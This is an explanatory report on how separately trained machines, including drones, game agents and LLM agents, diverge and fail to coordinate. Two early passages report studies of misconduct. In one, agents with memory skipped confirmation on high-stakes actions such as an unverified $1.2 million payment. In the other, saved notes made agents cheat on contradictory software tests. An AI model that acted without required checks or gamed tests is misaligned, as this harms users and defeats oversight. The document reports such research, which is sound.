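In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a larger simulation in which 50 agents with different personas wrote to one another on simulated social media. They ran it ten times from the same starting point. Of 37 measures of the world as a whole, such as how densely connected the agents were, 32 stayed stable across the runs. However, individual agents depended heavily on their memories. When the researchers gave one agent another's memory, its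 behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's.

An owner who checks only fleet-wide averages could therefore miss large differences between units, just as average scores didn't show where image classifiers disagreed on individual pictures. The transplants also suggest that an owner could correct such differences by copying a text memory from one agent to another, a remedy unavailable for drones with different networks.

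### What makes a lesson appropriate

The U.S. Air Force's 2015 question about appropriate lessons concerns a lesson's scope, the set of situations in which it is right.

Some lessons apply generally. If a drone learns that its battery drains faster in cold air, every drone with the same battery could use that lesson. Others, such as Drone B's caution about climbing, apply only locally. *Validation for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Sitterle, Collopy and Petrillo, 2019), a presentation for a Pentagon-sponsored research review, sums up this problem as "Here ≠ There", meaning that training in one theatre of operations often does not transfer to another.

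Agents also learn some lessons by accident. Ye and colleagues' agents sometimes had to find the distance between two places on a map website that did not always load. When it failed, an agent might estimate the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest path over the surface of a sphere. Roads are usually longer, but the estimate was occasionally accepted as correct, so the agent saved the method. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent later used the formula. Whether it happened was largely luck, which may be one reason the runs on map tasks differed so much.

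Success is therefore not enough to show that a lesson is appropriate. Ye and colleagues correctly told the agents whether they had passed each task, but the agents still saved a bad method because it sometimes worked. More information about why a task had failed and clearer instructions about what the website allowed raised the success rate in one shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%, but agents with no memory scored 54.8%.

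A lesson that is right where the system learned it can also cause harm elsewhere if the system drops the condition attached to it. In a minimal example from Liang and colleagues, acting without asking is fine in one setting and harmful in all others. An agent following a note that includes the condition "in this setting" does no harm. Without the condition, the agent's rate of harmful actions rises to the share of its work outside that setting. Drone B's weight of 0.4 is also a lesson without its condition. The toy policy has no input for trees, so it cannot store "be careful about climbing when there are branches overhead" and becomes careful everywhere.

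To see how often agents drop conditions, Liang and colleagues gave them small chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. Across five models, between 69% and 94% of the notes the agents wrote recorded this request as a standing rule. The researchers loaded the notes into new sessions with much higher stakes, such as a pending $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time on average. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of trials, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%.

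Writing down the condition may not be enough. Even when the two models received a full transcript of the original chore, which showed exactly what the user had been talking about, they acted without checking in 10% to 60% of trials. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose this failure, so the rates do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Memories can also lose their limits without any new experience. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that repeatedly summarises its notes can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one.

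In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions correctly updating software tests that had gone out of date. They then faced tasks whose tests contradicted the written requirements, so they could pass only by cheating. Their notes from the earlier sessions raised the cheating rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%, but that of Claude Fable 5 only from 18% to 19%. A fleet that mixes models could therefore learn different lessons from the same experience.

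### How common learning in service is

The word "adaptive" covers several practices. Sitterle and colleagues arranged systems on a scale. At one end are systems that their makers train and then field "as is". Further along are those that adjust their parameters to new data after release, and at the far end are those that develop both their algorithm and their parameters in the field. Many products that companies advertise as learning from experience belong at the first end, because the maker gathers data from units in use, retrains one policy centrally and sends it to all of them. Those units differ only while they are running different versions.

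Published counts of systems that learn in service are scarce. The sepsis tool is one of the most widely used learned systems in medicine, and the hospitals in these studies used a version that was trained locally and then frozen. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still had the first version, which has one formula for everyone. Machines that change their own weights while working, as Drones A and B do, seem uncommon outside research, partly because the law limits such changes.

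Learning through saved notes is spreading faster, because a developer can add a memory to an agent without retraining the model. Liang and colleagues say persistent memory is becoming a standard component of agents. How much drift this causes in practice is unknown. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests how far stored preferences can distort an agent's work in worst-case scenarios, and lists the rate of drift in ordinary deployments as an open problem.

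### DARPA's Learning Introspective Control programme

In August 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced Learning Introspective Control (LINC), a programme for machines that adapt in service and report the changes to their operators. Military vehicles stay in use for decades, and crews modify them in ways the designers did not foresee. According to SpaceWar's *Enabling Military Systems to Adapt to the Unexpected* (2021), the Humvee had a design life of 15 years, and modernisation was due to extend the fleet's average age to more than 37. John-Francis Mergen, who managed LINC, pointed out in DARPA's announcement (2021) that every added part or modification changes a machine's safe operating limits.

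DARPA's *LINC* page describes software that continually compares a vehicle's motion, measured by the vehicle's sensors, with a learned model of how it should move. If the difference might threaten stability or control, the software changes the control law, the formula that turns commands into movements of the rudder or motors. It then informs the operator, who may be a person or another machine.

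Suppose a boat normally turns at up to 10 degrees per second, and damage cuts this to 6. The software can multiply every rudder command by 10/6, so that a request for 3 degrees per second still produces 3, but a request for 8 is now impossible. The damaged boat and an undamaged one have different control laws, but they respond identically to requests of up to 6 degrees per second. This kind of adaptation can make a fleet's behaviour more uniform even as its software diverges. The operator most needs to know the new limit, and LINC is meant to calculate a safe operating range after each change.

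According to the announcement, drone swarms also cannot quickly settle on a common response when one drone is damaged. A new control law may keep the damaged drone in the air, but the others still fly as if it could turn as sharply as before.

Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, demonstrated its LINC system with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 2025. Despite wind and a failed thruster, a 1.5-metre uncrewed boat had to hold its position beside a 5-metre one, as ships do when transferring supplies at sea. A person steering without help kept the boat in the safe zone 63% of the time. This rose to 82% when the software compensated for disturbances while the person steered, and to 94% when the software steered and the person only set the speed and position. In that last mode, the boat also recovered from hazards 61% faster on average than under manual control.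 Purdue University and the defence company Saab have been working on the same position-holding task for LINC.

Aurora's results measure how well the boat stayed in position, which matters for safety, but not how well its operators understood what had changed. To test their understanding, researchers could disable a thruster and ask operators to predict the boat's next turn, with and without the software's messages. They could then move the operators to an undamaged boat and ask again.

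## Why two capable systems can fail to coordinate

Suppose two drones from different suppliers fly towards each other along a narrow valley. Each supplier has rehearsed this meeting thousands of times in its own simulator, using copies of its own drone, and has never seen a collision. But one supplier's drones always swerve to their left and the other's always swerve to their right. The two drones therefore turn towards the same wall of the valley and collide.

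Neither drone is faulty on its own. Their failure to coordinate falls under the part of the third premise that concerns machines working with machines. Most of the evidence on this comes from cooperative games, where researchers can pair systems that have never worked together thousands of times without damaging anything.

### Conventions, self-play and cross-play

A convention is an arbitrary choice that works only if all partners make the same one. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right, which lets drivers avoid one another without knowing where the others are going. Driving on the left works equally well if everyone does it. Many other differences between policies are harmless. For example, a drone that climbs steeply can fly beside one that climbs gently if both keep their distance.

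To find out whether agents depend on private conventions, researchers compare two scores. Self-play is the score of agents with the partners they trained with, and cross-play is their score with partners trained separately. In a task with two roles, each training run produces a policy for each role. Let run A produce *A*₁ and *A*₂, let run B produce *B*₁ and *B*₂, and let *J* be the average score of a pair. The self-play score of run A is *J*(*A*₁, *A*₂), and the cross-play score of the two runs is

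XP(A, B) = ½ [*J*(*A*₁, *B*₂) + *J*(*B*₁, *A*₂)]

*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) illustrates this with two chess players greeting each other. They score 1 if both offer a handshake or both offer a fist bump, and −1 otherwise. A pair trained on handshakes scores 1, and so does a pair trained on fist bumps. If the pairs swap partners, the cross-play score is ½ [(−1) + (−1)] = −1.

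If a large number of runs split evenly between the two greetings, the average cross-play score is about 0, although no pair scores 0. Average cross-play scores often hide a mixture of pairs that work well and pairs that fail completely.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine indistinguishable levers pay 1 each, and the tenth pays 0.9.

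Agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers and score 1 every time. Agents from different runs have probably settled on different levers. If each run picks one of the nine at random, two such agents match with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 on average.

Two strangers who both avoid arbitrary choices would pull the tenth lever and score 0.9. That is slightly less than the other levers give, but the tenth is the only one that each can expect the other to single out. Ordinary training never teaches agents to pull it, because an agent whose partner always makes the same choice has no reason to accept 0.9 instead of 1.

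### How Other-Play avoids arbitrary choices

Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, finds the tenth lever in three steps:

1. Before training, the designer lists the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. Any shuffle of the nine equal levers qualifies. A shuffle that moves the tenth does not, because it changes what that lever pays.
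2. At the start of each practice game, the computer draws a random symmetry for each player. One player's "lever 3" may now be the other's "lever 7".
3. The agents play, and the reward adjusts the policy in the usual way.

With this shuffling, an agent that always pulls "lever 3" matches its partner only one time in nine, even though the partner has the same policy. The tenth lever never moves. If the policy pulls it with probability *p* and otherwise pulls one of the nine, the expected score is

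0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9

This is 0.11 when *p* is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when *p* is 1. Across 30 seeds, Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents settled on the tenth lever and scored 0.9 both in training and with partners they had not trained with. Ordinary agents scored 1 in training but failed to coordinate with new partners.

Other-Play requires a correct list of the task's symmetries. These are easy to list for the levers, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding a task's symmetries is computationally hard. Both designers must also use Other-Play. An Other-Play agent paired with an ordinary one scores nothing, because the ordinary agent never pulls the tenth lever.

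Other-Play also needs one lever that differs from the rest. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, Other-Play agents would match only one time in ten. The drones in the valley have the same problem, since left and right are mirror images. Unless they have a slightly worse but unmistakable alternative, Other-Play can do no better than chance, and somebody has to settle the choice with a written rule.

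Two later methods do not need a list of symmetries. Muglich and colleagues search automatically for relabellings that turn one high-scoring policy into another, and report better cross-play than with the game's known symmetries. Cui and colleagues train a first agent with a partner that acts at random, then train each new agent with the previous one. The random partner's actions carry no hidden messages, so the first agent cannot learn a private code. In principle, separate teams that start from the same random partner should arrive at compatible policies.

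### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. They try to build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place, up to 25. A player can spend one of a limited supply of tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends early if the team plays three cards out of order.

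Good players give hints extra meaning. Suppose the red stack has reached 2 and your partner has just drawn a red 3. Cui and colleagues trained one agent that would hint "3" here and another that would hint "red". Both hints meant that the partner should play the card. Either convention works if both players use it.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of several methods, using four network designs and three seeds for each design. Ordinary agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", which its partner read as "play your second card".

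Other-Play, with the five colours as the symmetry, raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93. Training agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable raised cross-play slightly more, to 17.65, probably because it made them rely on what hints literally revealed. Combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading ordinary agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the ordinary one. The ordinary agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seeds, so a good cross-play score between seeds does not guarantee success with other kinds of partner.

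### Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations

Systems that have not trained together can also fail when their conventions do not clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simple guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can tell which she saw. But a Bob trained with an Alice who always used the same buttons had seen only a few of the bulbs, and he failed when a new partner lit another. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

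The same problem explains much of the poor coordination in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a small kitchen. In one kitchen, ordinary agents averaged 163 points with their training partners and 59 with unfamiliar ones. Gessler and colleagues then started training games from situations that had arisen when unfamiliar agents played together, though each agent still trained only with its own partner. The averages rose to 184 and 140, so the gap shrank from 104 points to 44. Rival suppliers could use this remedy only if they shared recordings of their systems working together.

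The researchers built Overcooked V2 to test conventions more directly. Each cook sees only the nearby squares, and in the test kitchens only one can see which recipe to make. The right dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. There are three kinds of kitchen, each with a simple and a more complex version:

- In the demonstration kitchens, the informed cook can show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in a shared pot.
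- In the recipe-button kitchens, that cook can press a button that reveals the recipe for a small fee.
- In the delivery-feedback kitchens, the cooks learn only whether each delivered dish was right.

In the simple demonstration kitchen, ordinary agents scored an average of 172 with their own partners and 36 with strangers. In the simple delivery-feedback kitchen, their average fell from 145 to −81, or roughly four more wrong dishes than right ones per game. The agents had invented signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Strangers did not understand these signals and either stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish. Practice from unfamiliar situations raised the score with strangers to 112 in the demonstration kitchen, but only to −55 in the delivery-feedback kitchen, where more varied practice could not give the agents shared signals.

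### Agreeing during the task

Partners who meet repeatedly can try to agree as they go. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs et al., 2024) uses a two-round game in which two players try to choose the same lever from ten equal ones, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. Suppose they choose different levers in the first round. If both copy their partner, they swap levers and fail to match again, as they do if neither copies. If each copies with probability ½, they match half the time. To do better, they need another convention to decide who copies whom.

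One solution is to train an agent that always adapts. Hammond and colleagues shuffle the labels during training so that the agent encounters many versions of its partners' conventions and learns to recognise new ones. This raised Hanabi scores with unseen partners by up to 17%. Sriraman and colleagues object that an agent trained only to follow will accept a poor convention even when its partner could switch to a better one. They train their agents with partners that can follow some conventions but not others, which teaches the agents to test what a new partner can do before deciding whether to lead or follow.

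### Different seeds, implementations and methods

Researchers usually measure cross-play between runs of the same code with different seeds, but two suppliers would each write their own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters using Yokai, a cooperative game in which players look at face-down cards and try to group them by colour. They produced 22 versions of Other-Play by varying details such as the network type, starting weights and learning-rate schedule, and trained each version with eight seeds. They dropped eleven versions that played too poorly with their own partners to be informative.

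Agents averaged 4.89 with others of the same version and 4.85 with those of a different version, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers tested only one game and one coordination method, and a single team wrote all the versions, so agents from independent suppliers might differ more.

Changing the training method can matter far more. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested Hanabi agents trained with a reward for keeping their choices varied. These agents averaged 24.43 with agents from other seeds, almost a perfect score, but 4.41 with Will-Hanabi, a program that plays by conventions popular among human players. Will-Hanabi scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, so both partners were competent. The paper counts a game as zero if the team loses all its lives, which makes failures look worse than under Hu and colleagues'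 scoring.

### Policies written as code

In 2026, Hayler and colleagues found that policies written by older language models coordinated poorly even in simple tasks. Many researchers expected that further progress would require new training methods. Chirra and colleagues instead used newer general-purpose models and let them test and revise their work. Their main result, published that November, reversed the earlier finding for two of these games.

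Each model received a description of the game, ordinary coding tools and two hours to write a program that would score well with independently written partners. It could test drafts only with copies of the same program, and its tools gave it no access to the internet or the game's source code. Every run started in an empty workspace, and the wording of the instructions varied between runs. The finished program played the final games without consulting the language model.

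The researchers ran each model six times and had each pair of programs play 1,024 games. In the table, a stranger is an agent from another run of the same method or model.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training, own partner | Ordinary training, stranger | Other-Play, stranger | GPT-6 Astra's code, stranger | Claude Fable 5.1's code, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 | 36 | 47 | 191 | 196 |
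| Demonstration, complex | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Recipe button, simple | 154 | −55 | 4 | 137 | 134 |
| Recipe button, complex | 164 | −12 | −9 | 150 | 130 |
| Delivery feedback, simple | 145 | −81 | −3 | 155 | 172 |
| Delivery feedback, complex | 194 | −30 | −11 | 177 | 218 |

The recipe button resembles the tenth lever because using it lowers the score slightly, but any partner can understand it. In the simple recipe-button kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138 with their own partners, while ordinary agents with a private code scored 154, but the programs' scores barely fell with unfamiliar partners. In the delivery-feedback kitchens, no fixed code works, and some programs tried to establish a new convention when they detected that a partner had departed from the old one.

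Programs written by different companies' models also worked together. In every tested version of Overcooked V2 and Yokai, pairs of programs by different models outscored pairs of agents trained with the best earlier method from different random seeds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 made the strongest pairing. In a version of Yokai where players must remember what they have seen, Other-Play scored zero. Fable's programs averaged 6.9 with one another and Astra's averaged 6.5, while human pairs averaged 5.7 over only 25 games.

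Some programs still score lower with unfamiliar partners. In the complex delivery-feedback kitchen, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with their own partners but 120 with one another. Programs by GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, scored 67 and 4. The drop depends on the instructions as well as ability. When told to maximise the score with their own partner, the more capable models scored higher but lost more with unfamiliar partners.

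Trained networks are still better at Hanabi when they play with their own kind:

| Hanabi policy | Own partner | Other runs | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to keep its choices varied | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Fable's code | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Fable's code, given written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by Fable's code | 24.31 | 23.98 | 21.69 |

Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long history of play. Their remedy combines the two approaches. A network practises with itself, but its training also penalises it for departing from the actions that the written program would choose:

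*L* = *L*(self-play) + 0.2 · *L*(imitation)

The program supplies the convention, and the network learns to play well within it. The written conventions in the table are the ones Will-Hanabi follows, and they help only with partners that use them. With two other bots, trained on records of human games, Fable's code scored 18.17 with the conventions and 19.34 without them.

### Shared background knowledge

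The programs may fit together because the models that wrote them learned from much the same text. People coordinate through shared knowledge too. Hu and colleagues mention the puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and must choose a meeting place without talking. A famous landmark is a good choice because each friend knows that the other has heard of it.

The test kitchens might also have been in the models' training data. To check, Chirra and colleagues asked the models about the benchmark. Both Claude models they questioned could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could name none, and no model could draw any kitchen correctly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens. In one, Astra's programs scored 74 with their own partners and 66 with strangers, while ordinary agents scored 90 and 31. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

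Models may also coordinate because they share more general knowledge, which is harder to rule out. Two models that have both read thousands of recipes may agree that putting an onion in the pot means "make onion soup", even if neither has heard of Overcooked V2. The same companies' models often choose the same wrong answers on tests, so they probably also make similar choices as programmers. Researchers could measure the effect of this shared knowledge by replacing the onions and pots with meaningless symbols and seeing how much cross-play scores fall. If the scores fell sharply, a drone maker could not expect the same success in a task that people rarely write about.

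### Separately trained driving policies

Researchers often train a driving policy entirely among copies of itself. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They negotiated intersections without collisions but performed worse than an earlier system on two standard benchmarks, partly because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

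*CounterPlay* (2026) starts with a driving policy that had already practised with copies of itself for 100 billion steps. In traffic controlled by other software, the policy still caused collisions or hesitated until it ran out of time. *CounterPlay* returns to moments before these failures and trains the policy to try other driving styles. This improved its results in all eight kinds of traffic tested, with larger gains in traffic less like its own.

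In a more encouraging direct cross-play test, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained policies from five random seeds and found that they did almost as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Training started from a policy that imitated human drivers, which then practised on a new city's map and was penalised for departing from its original behaviour. The policies probably coordinated well because human driving habits had already settled most of the arbitrary choices. Policies from two companies with different data and methods would have less in common.

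The same study also tested a policy where its driving convention was wrong. The policy, trained in Boston, where traffic keeps right, reached its goal in 56% of test scenes in Boston and 42% in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Some of its cars drifted into the oncoming lane and crashed head-on. But when Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, success rose only to 44%. Most of the failures had other causes, such as narrower lanes and different junctions. Training on the Singapore map raised success to over 90%. As in the original Overcooked, unfamiliar situations hurt performance more than clashing conventions did.

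Comparable tests of separately trained flight policies are hard to find.

### From games to vehicles and drones

The games show that even a perfect record with copies of itself is weak evidence of how a system will do with strangers. They are a poor guide to how often real vehicles will fail to coordinate. In the games, a player who pulls the wrong lever cannot take it back, whereas two cars approaching a junction can watch each other, slow down and try again. Lanes and signs also remove many arbitrary choices.

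In other respects the games are too easy. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that coordination methods usually assume every designer knows exactly the same problem. Their counterexample is a group of rescue robots from different manufacturers in an earthquake zone, each with slightly different sensors and a different picture of the task. In the lever game, if one supplier's records wrongly list lever 4 as the one that scores 0.9, both suppliers can apply Other-Play perfectly and still score nothing. Anwar and colleagues propose training agents on many slightly wrong versions of a problem so that they learn to allow for such errors.

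The players in these games also share a single score, whereas two companies' cars may have conflicting goals, such as each going first. The average result across pairs can be good even if one pair of drones always collides.

A buyer can find policies that fail to coordinate by testing each pair separately. Five suppliers' policies form ten pairs, and testing each pair twice, with the roles swapped the second time, takes twenty sets of simulated flights. Suppliers could provide sealed copies of their policies without revealing how they work. The buyer would have to repeat the tests involving a supplier's policy whenever that supplier released an update, because the new version may pass other aircraft on the opposite side.

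## Shared message formats and shared rules of behaviour

A buyer who tests every pair of policies soon has too many tests to run. If six suppliers each have two versions in service, there are 66 pairs to test. If all suppliers followed a common standard, the buyer could examine each of the twelve versions once. The saving depends on what the standard covers, because two drones can exchange messages perfectly and still collide.

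### Four layers of interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to work together safely on a task. It has four layers, and each depends on the ones before it:

- **Connection.** A signal from one system reaches the other.
- **Message format.** The receiver divides the signal into the right fields, so that "300" arrives as an altitude and not as a speed.
- **Shared meaning.** Both systems take "300" to mean the same thing. If the sender means metres above sea level and the receiver assumes metres above the ground, then over ground at 250 metres the receiver places the sender 250 metres too high.
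- **Compatible behaviour.** What the systems do with the information fits together. The two drones in the valley could have known each other's exact position and still turned towards the same wall.

An interface standard covers how systems exchange messages, while a behavioural standard covers what they do in shared situations. Engineers have had most success with the lower layers. In *Achieving Warfighting Lethality via System and Semantic System-of-Systems Model-Based Engineering*, Hunt, Allport and colleagues (2021) credit traditional methods with handling the transport and syntax of data. Skayl, which published the paper, considers new protocols necessary but not sufficient, and wants designers to also define meaning and behaviour explicitly.

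Crewed forces already have trouble interpreting shared data consistently. CNA's *Navy Interoperability* describes a destroyer, a radar plane and a fighter that exchange tracking data about one approaching jet but show the jet's location, trajectory or identity differently. People on board can at least notice the mismatch and discuss it.

### Two munitions and one vehicle

Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a harder case in CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025). In a fictional war in 2035, a surveillance drone spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees. A commander sends two loitering munitions (drones that search for a target and then dive into it) from different manufacturers. One identifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, while the other classifies it with high confidence as a friendly personnel carrier.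 Jamming stops them from contacting a human, their batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

The munitions may have a perfect connection and a common message format. Suppose each sends the other a number, so that the first reports a 95% chance that the vehicle is hostile and the second reports 5%. If both numbers are accurate, the two drones' errors are independent, and the vehicle was equally likely to be either at the start, the evidence cancels out:

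odds of hostile = (0.95/0.05) × (0.05/0.95) = 1

That is a 50% chance. But suppose tests have shown that when the second drone reports 95% confidence, it is right only 70% of the time. Its report is then weaker evidence, and the odds become 19 × (0.3/0.7), or about 8 to 1, an 89% chance. The drones can combine their reports sensibly only if both makers mean the same thing by "95%".

Even if the systems agree on a probability, they need a rule for acting on it. Wallin considers several. The munitions could defer to the surveillance drone, which may have the best sensors. They could call off the strike if any system is uncertain that the target is hostile. Or each could follow its own logic. If one maker chose to defer to the drone and the other chose to call off the strike when in doubt, one munition would attack alone. The commander sent two because disabling a tank would probably take both,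 so a lone attack could endanger friendly troops without reliably destroying an enemy.

Either of the first two rules would make the pair consistent without making it correct. Under deference, the pair repeats the surveillance drone's mistakes. Under caution, the enemy has an easy defence, since fooling one munition is enough to stop both.

Wallin places systems on a continuum by how well they interoperate, illustrated with US military case studies. He mainly proposes that the Pentagon explore behavioural standards comparable to the training, tactics and procedures that human operators learn, such as a rule that systems automatically keep out of the way of one another's movements and weapons. He also wants leaders in each service to prevent programmes from developing related systems in isolation, and testers to certify that systems work together. Shared simulators could help even where suppliers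 do not coordinate directly, because each would be designing for the same simulated world.

### What interface standards settle

STANAG 4586, NATO's main interface standard for drones, dates from the early 2000s and lets one control station work with drones from different makers. The station sends commands and receives reports in a common set of messages, and a module from each drone's maker translates between these and the drone's own format. The standard defines five levels of control. At level 1 an operator only receives a drone's pictures and other data indirectly, at level 3 the operator can steer its camera, and at level 5 the operator has full control, including launch and landing.

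Shared message formats are useful to an alliance because a Dutch operator could in principle take over an Italian drone in flight. But a standard command to fly to a certain point does not determine how the drone gets past a mast on the way. An operator who switches drones may therefore mispredict the manoeuvre, even though the controls are the same.

The US Air Force has gone further with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It splits their software into two parts. According to a US Air Force briefing, the aircraft's manufacturer is responsible for flight autonomy, which performs the primary flight functions. Mission autonomy, which carries out the tactics, can come from another company. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) standardises the connection between the two, so suppliers can update the tactical software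 without changing the flight software.

Flights in 2026 showed that the connection works. In February, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A. On 24 February, Anduril's YFQ-44A completed a series of tests under Shield AI's Hivemind software, then switched to Anduril's own Lattice software in the air and repeated them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports that Hivemind had by then flown an older General Atomics drone, but had flown the YFQ-42A only in simulation.

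In June the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production and chose six companies to compete on mission software, funding three of them first. It aims to choose a primary supplier for the first batch of more than 150 aircraft in summer 2027, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The service published A-GRA in July. By October, an F-22 pilot had directed a YFQ-44A from the air, according to Singsit (2026) in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two drones of each type flew to Florida in early December for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed aircraft.

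The February switch tested whether the software worked with the aircraft. Hivemind and Lattice ran at separate times, so they never had to coordinate, and completing the same planned tests is weak evidence that they would respond alike to unplanned events. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit developing tactics for the drones, acknowledged that the competing systems are neither the same nor completely equal. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the public page for the standard, describes it as a "universal interface standard". Such a standard makes it easy to install different suppliers' software, which can increase the variety of behaviour in a fleet.

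A single primary supplier would leave fewer behaviours to reconcile, but the purchasing plan also lets the Air Force buy licences from any of the six companies at any time over six years, which could leave more.

### How two airliners agree which one climbs

Airliners carry a behavioural standard that settles a problem much like the one in the valley. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is a box that watches for nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control. If a collision threatens, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two boxes must choose opposite directions within seconds:

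1. Each box sends out radio queries, and the transponders of other aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay in the reply gives the distance. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives a rough time to collision.
2. At cruising altitude, the box alerts the pilots when about 48 seconds remain and issues an instruction at about 35 seconds. Two jets that approach head-on at 450 knots each close at a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so they are then 8.75 nautical miles apart.
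3. The box projects both flight paths and works out whether climbing or descending would leave the larger vertical gap. It sends its choice to the other aircraft as a restriction, such as "do not pass above me".
4. If the other box has not yet chosen, it must pick a direction that respects the restriction. If both have picked the same direction at the same moment, the box on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

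The rule works because every device contains it. It could equally well have required the aircraft with the lower transponder address to give way, since the address is just an identification number.

The standard also covers the pilots. It assumes they will react within about five seconds and climb or descend at roughly 1,500 feet per minute. In the remaining 30 seconds each aircraft moves about 750 feet, creating a gap of 1,500 feet if one climbs and the other descends. If both descend at the same rate, the manoeuvre adds no vertical separation.

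### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working two stations alone and noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision avoidance systems issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew complied, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, who did not know what the systems had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

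The boxes had coordinated correctly, but there was no firm rule about which takes priority when a box and a controller give conflicting instructions. German investigators found that the international rules and the instructions from manufacturers and operators were incomplete and partly contradictory. Crews from different airlines could therefore have learned different things about the same equipment.

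There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend while its collision-avoidance system was advising a climb. The violent last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow the system even when a controller tells them otherwise.

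In 2008, engineers also finished a revision of the collision-avoidance system that made it better at detecting when the other aircraft is not complying and reversing its own instruction in time. European regulators required existing airliners to have the revision by December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

Given this history, a behavioural standard for drones has to rank every source of instructions, including the remote pilot, the mission software and the safety software. It also has to provide for partners that break the rule, because some will have old software, a damaged radio or a human in charge who has decided to do something else.

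### Collision rules at sea

Ships follow a looser behavioural standard, the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). When two powered ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). When their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other holds its course and speed. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one it is passing.

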